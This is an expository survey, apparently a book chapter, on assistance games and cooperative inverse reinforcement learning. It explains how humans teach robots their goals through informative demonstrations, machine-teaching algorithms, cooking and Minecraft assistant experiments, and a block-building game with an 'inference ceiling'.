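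The robot learns only an interval containing θ, but that is nearly always enough for it to choose what to make. If it knew θ exactly, it would make 50 of each whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9 (about 0.4444 and 0.5556). The human asks for this by making one of each when θ is between about 0.4457 and 0.5543. Her interval is slightly narrower because she also counts the points she loses on her own two items by signaling. At θ = 0.445, asking for 50 of each would improve the robot's output by only 0.05 points and lose her 0.11 on her own items, so she lets the robot make staples.

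Averaged over the prior, the pair earns 69 points with expert demonstrations and 69.27 with the human's best response. If she could tell the robot θ outright, the pair would earn 69.28. Her departure from expert behaviour therefore gains almost everything that exact knowledge of θ could add, but that is only 0.28 points. The pair would earn 51.5 if the robot ignored her and always made 50 of each, so most of the benefit of communication in this game comes from the ordinary expert demonstration.

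A robot that keeps assuming the human is an expert can become certain of a false value of θ. When θ is 0.49 and the robot sees one of each, it becomes certain that θ is 0.5. This does no harm here, because the game ends after the robot's reply. In a longer game, the robot would have no reason to ask her anything more about θ, and no later evidence could change its belief.

The game also has a backwards convention, in which the robot answers two staples with 90 paperclips and two paperclips with 90 staples. A human who wants paperclips should then make two staples, and if she does, the robot's reply is correct. Neither player can gain by switching alone, even though this convention earns only 68.28 points on average. Starting from expert behaviour leads the players to the better convention, because an expert who prefers staples already makes staples.

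An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether the result depends on giving the two players different actions, and in this game it does. If the robot could also make only two items, the three totals would be 4(1 − θ), 2 and 4θ, and one of each would again be best only at 0.5. If the human had the robot's options, she would make 50 of each as an expert whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, and the robot would copy her. The human needs to signal in the office-supplies game because the robot can make a good compromise, 50 of each, but she has no reason to make one of each when acting for herself. Even when the players have the same actions, though, copying isn't enough if they face different situations.

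### Showing a robot around a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested such a case in simulation. A human steers a robot around a grid from the middle while the robot observes. Halfway through the game, the simulation puts the robot on a random square, and the robot must then steer itself. The reward of a square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each of which is strongest at its centre and fades with distance. The robot knows where the centres are but not the weights, which make up θ and range from −1 to 1.

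An expert goes straight to the square with the highest reward and stays there. The robot then learns where that square is but little else, so it is poorly prepared to start near a second, slightly lower peak on the other side of the grid.

Working out the human's exact best response would be too expensive, so they used an approximation that takes advantage of how the robot learns. The robot runs maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that treats the human as Boltzmann-rational over whole paths. It adds up each feature along the path it saw, which gives the path's *feature counts*, and looks for weights under which a noisy human would produce those counts on average. The human should therefore choose a path whose counts are close to the average that the robot would expect under her true θ. This gives the rule

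$$\tau^H = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \phi(\tau)^\top\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2 .$$

φ(τ) is the feature counts of path τ, so the first term is the reward she collects along the way. $\phi_\theta$ is the feature counts that the robot would expect from someone with goal θ, and the second term penalises her for differing from them. With η = 0 she is an expert, and a larger η makes her give up more reward to be informative. The researchers set η by cross-validation before the game began. They would ideally have penalised the reward that the robot later loses through its mistakes, but that takes a lot of computation, so they used the squared distance, which is easier to compute.

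$\phi_\theta$ averages over the paths of a noisy human, who sometimes detours to the second peak. An expert's single path never goes there. The instructive path visits both peaks because it represents that average in a single path.

For each number of features, they drew 500 random sets of weights and tried both kinds of demonstration on each. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in his dissertation, where lower is better:

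| Measure | Features | Expert | Instructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Regret | 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in predicted paths | 3 | 5.53 | 0.1 |
| Difference in predicted paths | 10 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 3 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Distance between rewards | 10 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The first measure, regret, is the reward the robot loses by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the paths that the true and inferred weights predict, and the third is the distance between the rewards that the two sets of weights assign to the squares. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three, with F statistics above 962 and p below 0.0001. These values make chance an implausible explanation, but they don't measure the size of the benefit.

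With 10 features, instructive demonstrations reduced regret by 73% but the distance between the learned and true rewards by only 13%. The robot acted much better without learning the true reward much more accurately, as one would expect if it mostly needs to know which places have high reward.

The "human" in the experiment was an algorithm that knew how the robot would interpret each path, and one reviewer criticized the lack of real data. Another asked whether expert demonstrations did badly only because the robot saw a single path, which is probably a large part of the explanation. The expert always started in the middle, so repeating the demonstration would have produced the same path and wouldn't have helped. But a batch of noisy demonstrations would have come close to the expected feature counts without any deliberate teaching, and expert paths from several starting squares would have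 shown the robot more of the grid.

### A robot that expects some mistakes

Maximum-entropy IRL has a parameter for how reliably the robot expects the human to choose well. It plays the same role as β. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this parameter and found that the robot's regret after instructive demonstrations was lowest at intermediate values.

To see why, suppose one of two actions is better by 1 point under one goal and by 3 points under another. A robot with β = 0 expects the human to choose at random under both goals. A robot with β = 10 expects her to pick the better action more than 99.9% of the time under both. Neither robot learns much from her choice about which goal she has. A robot with β = 1 expects her to pick the better action 73% of the time under the first goal and 95% under the second, so her choices help it tell the goals apart. The same is true of whole paths.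 If the robot expects near-perfect behaviour, it expects the same optimal path under many goals, and the human can't single out hers by taking any particular path.

This experiment changed only the robot's expectations, while the human's noise level stayed the same. A robot that expected some mistakes could interpret a greater variety of paths.

Hadfield-Menell also studied how the human's mistakes affect what the robot can contribute. He used a different game, in which she tells the robot which action she prefers in each new state and the robot may overrule her. He measured how much more the pair earns than she would by controlling the robot directly. The robot has little to add if she is nearly always right. If she is often wrong, it could eventually add a great deal, but it learns slowly because each of her choices gives it very little information. The robot's contribution after a limited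 number of rounds may therefore be greatest when she makes a moderate number of mistakes.

### Choosing demonstrations in order to teach

In all these games, the human teaches only because she gets more reward when the robot is better informed. In *machine teaching*, teaching is itself the objective, and researchers look for the smallest set of examples from which a given learner will reach the right conclusion.

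Giving the robot an accurate estimate of θ can conflict with earning the most points. Suppose θ = 0.4 in the office-supplies game and the robot expects an expert. A teacher who cared only about the accuracy of the robot's estimate would make one of each item, which would lead the robot to a mean of 0.5 and earn the pair 51 points. Making two staples would lead it to a less accurate mean of 0.25 but earn 55.2 points.

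Cakmak and Lopes (2012) present an early algorithm of this kind for IRL in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*. The teacher chooses where each demonstration starts and follows the optimal path from there. The learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that each action it sees is at least as good as any other available action. Each comparison between actions is a linear inequality that rules out some of the possible weights. The algorithm estimates what share of the possible weights is left by drawing random ones and checking them against the inequalities. It then picks the starting point that reduces this share the most, and repeats. For a teacher with a deterministic policy, they sketch a proof that this greedy method does at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as well as the best possible choice.

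The most useful starting points are those where the teacher is close to indifferent between two routes. Suppose she loses 1 point for each step on gravel and 3.1 for each step on grass, but the robot doesn't know the grass penalty. If she can cross two squares of grass or walk around on six squares of gravel, she takes the gravel, and the robot learns that the grass penalty is at least 3. If the gravel route is only three squares long, she still takes it, but the robot learns only that the penalty is at least 1.5.

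Cakmak and Lopes tried the algorithm on two small maps with three features each. The first had one destination and two kinds of ground. A single demonstration was enough, whether the two kinds were equally undesirable or one was worse. The second map had two equally valuable destinations, and one demonstration wasn't enough because walking to one could also mean that the teacher wanted to avoid the other. With random starting points, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do as well on the first map, and 8 times as many on the second. Only 5 of 40 participants found the best starting points unaided, compared with 17 of another 40 who had read a short explanation of the idea.

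### Covering the constraints

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to measuring progress by the remaining share of weights. A small share doesn't guarantee that the robot will act well, so it is hard to know when to stop. The share can also reach zero too early. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions from the same square, each must be at least as good as the other, and the two inequalities together become an equation. The weights that satisfy it form a slice with no volume, so the algorithm reports that no uncertainty is left, even if the learner has seen nothing about some features.

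Their own method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), aims directly at the teacher's policy:

1. Compute the optimal policy and list every inequality that it implies about the weights.
2. Remove the redundant ones, meaning those that follow from the rest.
3. Generate demonstrations from each possible starting point, and work out which of the remaining inequalities each one establishes.
4. Pick the demonstration that establishes the most new inequalities, and repeat until none are missing.

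One of their examples is a grid of two rows and three columns. The destination is in the top left corner, the square to its right is grey, and the other squares are white. The discount factor is 0.9. From the top right corner, the teacher walks round the grey square. This detour is two steps longer, and after discounting it is worth taking only if the penalty for a grey square is at least 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. The whole optimal policy depends only on this inequality and one other, which is that white squares are not worth lingering on. One demonstration from the top right corner establishes both, but a demonstration from elsewhere can leave open the possibility that grey and white squares carry the same penalty.

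Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was one action from one square. They ran the older algorithm with different numbers of random weights and stopped it when no further demonstration reduced the remaining share.

| How the teacher chooses | Actions shown | Reward lost | Wrong actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Lopes, 100,000 random weights | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31% | 9 minutes |
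| Cakmak and Lopes, 10 million random weights | 8.45 | 0.555 | 19% | 2.9 hours |
| Brown and Niekum | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| At random | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10% | negligible |

The older algorithm shows too few actions, which hurts the learner's performance. The comparison with random choice is less clear. Brown and Niekum conclude that SCOT needs significantly fewer actions than random sampling, but the average numbers of actions are nearly equal. The difference is in the learner's mistakes. After random demonstrations, it chose the wrong action on 10% of squares, though these mistakes had very little effect on its performance.

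They also state that SCOT comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the smallest possible set. That factor is the standard guarantee for a slightly different problem, in which the teacher tries to cover as many inequalities as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. When she must cover all of them with as few demonstrations as possible, the usual guarantee for a greedy method is weaker and worsens with the logarithm of the number of inequalities.

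SCOT succeeds once the learner has a reward that produces the teacher's policy in the environment where she taught, but that reward may be wrong in a different environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026) therefore extends the method to several environments. Its algorithm first picks environments that reveal different things about the reward, then low-effort pieces of feedback within each. In the paper's simulations, this left the learner with less regret in new environments than the same amount of feedback spread uniformly.

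They also let the teacher say which of two paths is better, correct a path, or stop the robot halfway, as well as demonstrate. With five pieces of feedback of one kind, demonstrations narrowed down the weights the most, because each compares the teacher's choice with many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them down the most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. A demonstration only compares the best path with the others, but the teacher can also be asked to compare two bad paths, which can reveal preferences that never affect her own behaviour. In the office-supplies game, an expert makes two staples whether θ is 0.48 or 0.49. If she could compare any two piles of supplies, her choice between 103 paperclips and 97 staples would show which of the two values is right.

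All these teachers depend on a learner that takes demonstrations at face value. Brown and Niekum prove that three common IRL methods infer exactly the inequalities SCOT relies on if the methods assume error-free demonstrations. Such a learner could mistake an instructive detour, like those in the grid experiment, for a preference. It also doesn't account for why the teacher chose these demonstrations over others, so it learns nothing from the ones she left out. Brown and Niekum built a learner that does account for this, and in a simulated ball-sorting task it learned more than a standard learner from the same demonstrations.

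## Cooking together with a robot that expects to be taught

In the office-supplies and grid games, the human finishes teaching before the robot does anything. When both work on the task from the start, the robot has to act before it knows the goal, and everything the human does both advances the task and gives the robot information about the goal. Malik and colleagues studied this situation in a kitchen game small enough to solve exactly.

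### Soup or a sandwich

A person wants either a sandwich, which takes one unit of meat and two of bread, or tomato soup, which takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. At each step, she and the robot each prepare one unit of any ingredient or do nothing. They get 1 point if they make the meal she wants and 0 otherwise. She can't tell the robot which meal she wants, and the robot starts by assigning each meal a probability of one half.

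The robot begins with meat, which both meals need. A literal human plans as if she were cooking alone. If she wants a sandwich she starts with meat or bread, and if she wants soup she starts with any of the three ingredients, choosing at random in each case. The probability of bread is therefore 1/2 for a sandwich and 1/3 for soup, so when the robot sees bread, its belief that she wants a sandwich becomes

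$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = 0.6.$$

Meat has the same effect. Only a tomato makes the robot certain that she wants soup, and she picks one in just a third of the games where she does. In the other two thirds, her choice makes the robot less confident of soup than it was before. She makes no mistakes here, so a more reliable literal human wouldn't help. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove a general version of this limit.

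In simulations with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, a literal human and a literal robot failed to make the right meal up to half the time, while the optimal cooperative pair always succeeded. Poor inference may not explain every failure, because if the literal human also starts with meat and the quantities must be exact, there is already too much meat for either recipe.

In the cooperative solution, she adds a tomato if she wants soup, and does nothing if she wants a sandwich.

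### How doing nothing becomes informative

Malik and colleagues call this wait pure signalling, because someone cooking alone would only lose time by it. With two cooks it needn't cost any time. They can prepare four units in two steps and a sandwich takes only three, so one of them has to be idle at some point anyway. Soup takes all four. Once the robot has made meat, her first move leaves these meals possible by the end of the second step:

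| Her first move | Sandwich | Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | No | No |
| Bread | Yes | Yes |
| Tomato | No | Yes |
| Nothing | Yes | No |

Bread is a sensible start to either meal, while starting with a tomato makes sense only for soup and waiting makes sense only for a sandwich. Bread could still signal a sandwich if the robot knew that she would have chosen a tomato for soup. Waiting is safer because the robot doesn't need to know this, though it does need to know that she counts on its help. If the robot thinks she plans as if alone, it can't infer her goal from a wait, because it expects her never to wait under either goal and Bayes' rule is undefined when an action has zero probability under every goal.

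The meaning of a wait depends on what the person would have done if she had wanted something else. In a similar kitchen designed by Fisac and colleagues, soup and salad both need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but salad also needs chopped spinach, and soup needs the tomatoes puréed. Both the person and the robot can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. The person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup.

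A literal robot sees the same actions but fails to work out the goal. It assumes she is acting as if it already knew what she wanted, in which case she might presumably wait for it to deal with the spinach.

### A choice and an interpretation that fit each other

To decide whether to wait, she has to predict what the robot will conclude. But the robot can't conclude anything without a view on when she would wait. Fisac and colleagues express this mutual dependence in three equations:

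$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big)$$

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\; b(\theta)$$

$$Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s', b', a'^H, a'^R; \theta)\,\big]$$

The first models her as a Boltzmann-rational chooser who has just seen the robot's move $a^R$ and knows its belief b. The second updates the robot's belief by Bayes' rule. The third gives the value of her action, Q, as the immediate reward r plus the value the pair can expect afterwards, when the robot takes the best action for its new belief b′ and she makes another noisy choice. So Q depends on b′, which depends on her choice probabilities, which depend on Q.

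They solve the equations backwards in time. No steps follow the last one, so Q there is just the reward. At each earlier step, they look for a fixed point, where her action values and the robot's update agree. The fixed-point idea comes from a model of human teaching by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), whose experiments suggest that people are good at finding such points.

The sandwich-or-soup kitchen is an example. Suppose that the meal must be ready in two steps, that she sees each of the robot's moves before making her own, and that she makes mistakes only in the first step, with β = 5. Suppose also that the robot tosses a coin between the two meals if she starts with bread. When she wants a sandwich, waiting is worth 1 point, making bread 0.5, and making a tomato or more meat 0. She therefore waits 91% of the time, makes bread 7.5% of the time and makes each of the others 0.6% of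 the time. When she wants soup, the figures for waiting and tomatoes swap. She is equally likely to make bread under either goal, so when the robot sees bread, both meals are equally likely and the assumed coin toss is as good as any other response. The pair makes the right meal 95% of the time.

However, other fixed points exist. If the robot takes bread to mean a sandwich, then bread is worth 1 point when she wants a sandwich and nothing when she wants soup. She makes bread about half the time in the first case and less than 1% of the time in the second, so the robot is right to interpret it that way. The pair now succeeds nearly 99% of the time. They would do equally well if bread meant soup. Two players could therefore both reason correctly and still misunderstand each other if each assumed a different meaning for bread.

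The backwards convention in the office-supplies game carried the same risk. Fisac and colleagues point out that when several conventions are possible, people tend to settle on the one that stands out most, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. The researchers expect that robots will have to take this into account.

They also solved their own kitchen with four recipes and a robot that starts with equal belief in each. The pairs made the right meal this often:

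| Human's reliability | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

With β = 2.5, the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot did about as well as a literal pair whose human made no mistakes. At β = 1, the human was so erratic that neither pair did well. Both the human and the robot change between the columns, so these figures don't separate the benefit of teaching from the benefit of interpreting it well.

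### Planning without listing every rule

In the single-agent version of a CIRL game, the coordinator chooses a rule for the human and an action for the robot, so it has $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A^R|$ options at each step. With three ingredients, each player has four actions, so there are 64 options for two recipes and 16,384 for six. Malik and colleagues modify the Bellman update, the step in which a planner computes the value of acting now from the values of what can happen next. Their change reduces the number of options to $|A^R|$, which is 4 in both cases.

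Their planner considers plans for the robot. A plan σ consists of an action $a^R$ to take now and a follow-up plan $v(a^H)$ for each thing the human might do. The planner records the value $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ of following the plan from each state s, which here includes the goal. Given the follow-ups, what she should do if she wants soup no longer depends on what she would do if she wanted a sandwich. The planner can therefore find her best action for each goal separately:

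$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

Finally, it weights each plan's values by the robot's belief and picks the plan with the highest total. Malik and colleagues prove that this still finds an optimal policy. To allow for a human who makes mistakes, they replace the maximum with an average over her choice probabilities. This works with any model of her that derives these probabilities from her action values, whereas Fisac and colleagues assume in their equations that she is Boltzmann-rational.

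In the two-step example above, this planner would pick one of the two better conventions for bread because it compares whole plans by their reward. The person would still need to expect the same convention.

With two ingredients and two recipes, standard value iteration took 4.4 seconds to find the optimal policy and the modified version took 0.07. With three recipes, the times were 395 and 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard version ran out of memory, but the modified one solved even the six-recipe game in about 0.3 seconds.

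Extra ingredients slow both methods down much more than extra recipes do. With three ingredients, the standard version hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The modified version probably still slows down with more ingredients because it has to consider the robot's possible replies to each of the human's actions, even though it no longer lists the human's rules. If each player has four actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign one reply to each of the human's actions. With six ingredients, each player has seven actions, and there are 7⁷ = 823,543 ways.

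*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* shows that some difficulty of this kind is unavoidable in a repeated game where, each round, the human acts once and the assistant replies once. Unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm that takes polynomial time per round can guarantee that the pair will learn to achieve more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint policy's reward. This is a worst-case result, so particular games may be much easier.

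For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues built their update into approximate planners. One such planner considers only a sample of possible beliefs. In an hour, its original version found no plan of any value for five ingredients, while the modified version found plans with the best possible value for up to seven. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still consider planning over beliefs too slow for a robot working with someone.

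### How often they make the right meal

Malik and colleagues also mixed different humans with different robots, using three ingredients and four recipes. Each robot had planned for one kind of human and then cooked with all four. "Noisy" humans are Boltzmann-rational, and "rational" ones make no mistakes. The robot's assumption about the human is at the top of each column:

| Actual human | Pedagogic, rational | Pedagogic, noisy | Literal, rational | Literal, noisy |
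|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

On average across the four robots, pedagogic humans succeeded in more than 90% of games, whether they were rational or noisy (prone to mistakes). Literal humans succeeded in about 70% if they were rational and about 40% if they were noisy.

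Nearly all of the benefit came from how the human behaved rather than from what the robot assumed, since a literal robot that expected no mistakes did as well with both pedagogic humans as the pragmatic robots did. In the soup-or-salad example, by contrast, the human's actions stay the same and only a pragmatic robot understands them. The robot in that example starts with a false belief, and the human's wait is the only evidence that could correct it. Many of the signals in this experiment may have been easier to interpret, such as a tomato.

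A follow-up experiment used more kinds of mistake and gave some of the humans a bonus of 0.25 points each time they waited. The bonus was a good test because waiting is a less reliable signal when a human likes waiting for its own sake. Pedagogic humans still did much better than literal ones.

All of these humans were simulated. To see whether people behave this way, Malik and colleagues ran what they call a very preliminary pilot with 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background. Each participant cooked with two virtual robots, one that had planned for a pedagogic human and one that had planned for a literal human. They played four games with each robot, one each with two, three, four and five recipes, and had two steps to make the meal in each game.

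Overall, the pragmatic robot was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It did clearly better with five recipes, but no better with two, three or four. Each participant played each version once, so the five-recipe comparison is based on 12 games per robot. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot.

The experimenters told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that would just watch them do the task, so the pilot can't show that people teach without a prompt. The label doesn't seem to have mattered much to them, though. Many described behaving similarly with both robots, and one said she always picked ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. A study of this size can't support the appendix's conclusion that there is "strong evidence" for the advantage of CIRL in practice.

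### Artificial teachers and learners

In the cooking task, a planner uses the rules of the game to work out how the person should teach and how the robot should learn. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) instead had two artificial agents learn similar strategies by trial and error. The agents were simulated robot arms that could arrange three blocks in 35 ways, some of which overlap. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together and the blue one is further away. If a teacher who wants blue next to green pushes blue over to the other two, the learner can't tell whether she wanted it next to green or next to red. If she moves green over to blue instead, her goal is clear.

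To learn this, the teacher practises reaching each goal and then infers from its own movements which goal it was pursuing. If the guess is right, it gets a bonus. The inference uses Bayes' rule, where the probability of a demonstration d under a goal g is the product of the probabilities that the agent's own policy gives to each move:

$$P(d \mid g) = \prod_i \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

When two goals could look alike, teachers trained this way gave ambiguous demonstrations 9% of the time, compared with 64% for teachers that had learned only to reach the goals.

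The learner uses its own policy in the same formula to guess the goal of each demonstration, and the teacher tells it whether the guess was right. A "pragmatic" learner also gets a bonus for recognising its own goals from its own movements. This makes its behaviour differ more from one goal to another, so the formula separates the goals more sharply. The researchers measured how often each learner inferred the teacher's goal and how often it could reach a goal itself:

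| Teacher and learner | Inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Reached, 100 | Inferred, 1,000 | Reached, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, literal | 31% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| Literal, "pragmatic" | 61% | 85% | 76% | 97% |
| Pedagogic, literal | 50% | 63% | 80% | 95% |
| Pedagogic, "pragmatic" | 69% | 89% | 85% | 97% |

Changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher when there were few demonstrations. With many demonstrations, changing the learner barely improved inference unless the teacher was also pedagogic.

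Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use "pragmatic" in a weaker sense than in the cooking task. They acknowledge that neither the teacher nor the learner has a model of the other. The learner assumes that the teacher acts as the learner itself would, without reasoning about why the teacher chose one demonstration over another. This assumption works well here partly because the two agents have the same body, the same goals and similar training.

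### The simulated humans behind a Minecraft assistant

None of these methods would work directly on the house-building game of Laidlaw and colleagues, which has about $10^{400}$ possible goals. Only the human sees the plan of the house. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one. Each player has just over 20,000 possible actions, so even if each of the human's actions conveyed as much information as possible, she would need more than 90 to identify one goal. But the assistant can help without knowing the whole plan. For instance, it can dig out the foundation with very little idea of what will stand on it.

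Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, replaces the exact belief with a neural network that takes all of both players' past actions as input. The network predicts which type of block belongs at each location in the grid and what the human will do next. The assistant then chooses its action by tree search, using these predictions to simulate possible futures. With one simulated human, it built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the human placed or broke from 200 to 158. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built 7% at best. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO did poorly because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time, from very noisy rewards.

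AssistanceZero finds a best response to a fixed simulated human, so what the assistant expects depends on how the researchers built that simulation. They tried eight models of the human. Two learned by reinforcement learning to build houses alone. Three learned to imitate recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half with an experienced player who couldn't see the plan. The last three models combined this imitation with planning, a method called piKL. The table shows the best version of each type that used recordings. Lower prediction error means a closer match to what real people did when building alone.

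| Simulated human | Prediction error | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 71% |
| Imitation and planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 91% |
| Real people | – | 95% |

The reinforcement learners built much faster than people and predicted them poorly. The imitators predicted people best but built too little, probably because their small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the piKL model for their main experiments.

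That model doesn't plan to teach. It assumes when looking ahead that the other player will do nothing, so it can't choose an action for its effect on the assistant. The two reinforcement learners had no partner to teach. The other models could have learned to teach only from the recordings, where people with a helper may have built in a way that made the plan clearer. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report whether people did this. Their assistant is therefore a best response to a mostly literal human. Its training doesn't make the human's choices and the assistant's interpretation adjust to each other, whereas the two do adjust in the fixed point of Fisac and colleagues.

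AssistanceZero still helped real people. Sixteen participants each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant trained by imitation. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the expert and 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant.

Participants were especially impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too high, the person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant breaks the rest. She may have meant to teach the assistant, but breaking a misplaced block also earns a point, so a literal human would do it too. The assistant can learn the height of the walls from this correction just as it would from a demonstration.

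## Block building and goals revealed by one action

The Minecraft players could wait for the assistant to make a mistake and then correct it. In a shorter task, a person may have only one move left, and that move may suit two goals equally well. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyse such a case in a game about building a shape from four blocks. A literal robot in this game can build the wrong shape whatever the human does, while a pragmatic robot can build the right one after seeing one move. They also describe a class of games in which a robot can compute this solution quickly, without planning over beliefs.

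### A block that fits both shapes

The human and the robot take turns placing blocks, and the human goes first. The robot is considering two shapes she might want. She doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces, as long as it is upright, so the robot learns nothing about her goal from her first block. The robot can then safely place its block on top of hers or beside it, because both shapes have a block in each position. Suppose the robot puts its block on top.

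Each player now has one block left. Goal A needs both at the side, and goal B needs one at the side and one on top. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each incorrect block:

| Human's block | Robot's block | Reward under A | Reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

A literal human who wants A always puts her block at the side. If she wants B, she has no preference, since she would eventually place both blocks if she were working alone, so she chooses each half the time. Let b be the robot's initial belief in A. When a literal robot sees a block at the side, this belief becomes

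$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b)\times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

The robot that watched someone take the pavement did the same calculation. The formula already assumes that the human makes no mistakes, so a more careful human can't raise the result. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this result an *inference ceiling*.

If the robot assigns probability p to the human wanting A, it expects 2p points from answering with a side block and 2(1 − p) from answering with a top block, so it chooses the side only if p is above 1/2. When b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2, and a human who wants A can't get it with either of her two moves. If she places a side block, the robot answers with a top block, which completes B. If she places a top block, the robot becomes certain that she wants B and answers with a side block, which also completes B.

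The ceiling also applies to any number of goals. If n(θ) is the number of actions that are best for a literal human with goal θ, the robot's belief after seeing action a is

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)/n(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')/n(\theta')}$$

for each goal that a suits best, and 0 for all others. The sum covers only the goals that a suits best. A goal with few good actions gains on a goal with many, as A gains on B here. But as long as a is best for at least two goals that the robot considers possible, it can't become certain of either.

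### How anticipating the robot breaks the tie

A pedagogic human chooses her block by predicting how a literal robot will answer. Suppose b is 0.2. If she puts her block at the side, the robot's belief in A rises to 1/3, so answering with the side is worth 2/3 of a point to the robot and answering with the top is worth 4/3. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have her expect a robot that is itself Boltzmann-rational. If its β is 1, it answers with the side with probability

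$$\frac{1}{1+e^{4/3-2/3}} \approx 0.34.$$

If she puts her block on top, the robot becomes certain of B. Answering with the side is then worth 2 points and answering with the top 0, so it makes the mistake of choosing the top only 12% of the time. Her two moves are therefore worth the following:

| Human's block | Expected reward under A | Expected reward under B |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
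| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A literal human who wants B is indifferent between the two moves. A pedagogic human who wants B prefers the top, because the robot is then less likely to spoil the shape. If she wants A, she prefers the side, even though the robot will probably respond with the wrong move. Because each goal now has a different best move, a pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side concludes that she wants A and adds its own block there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the same two moves are best whatever the robot initially believed, unless it was already certain.

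The robot becomes completely certain only in the limit where the human never makes a mistake. With b still at 0.2, a side block raises a pragmatic robot's belief in A to 0.31 if the human's β is 1, 0.71 if it is 5 and 0.95 if it is 10. The belief passes 1/2 when β is about 2.7. If b is 0.01, β must be around 270 for the belief to pass 1/2. With this lower prior, a human who wants B gains only 0.017 points by choosing the top, because the literal robot is almost as likely to answer correctly after a side block. Even a reasonably careful human who wanted B would therefore often choose the side.

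### The two conditions and the theorem

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game *action-separable* at a given state and belief if it meets two conditions. Both conditions compare the players with a pair in which the robot already knows the goal. Let $V^O(s;\theta)$ be the most this informed pair could earn from state $s$, and let $Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ be the most it could earn if its first actions were $a^H$ and $a^R$.

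The first condition is that **the sets of best pedagogic actions are disjoint.** Each goal's set contains all the actions that give a pedagogic human with that goal the highest value, including ties. No action may belong to more than one set.

The second is **zero-cost signalling.** For every goal θ and every action $a^H$ in its set,

$$\max_{a^R} Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = V^O(s;\theta).$$

In other words, the human can send the signal without giving up anything the informed pair could have earned. The block game meets this condition because two side blocks earn 2 points under A, a top block followed by a side block earns 2 under B, and no pair of blocks earns more. The office-supplies game doesn't meet it, because asking for 50 of each usually earns the human slightly less on her own two items.

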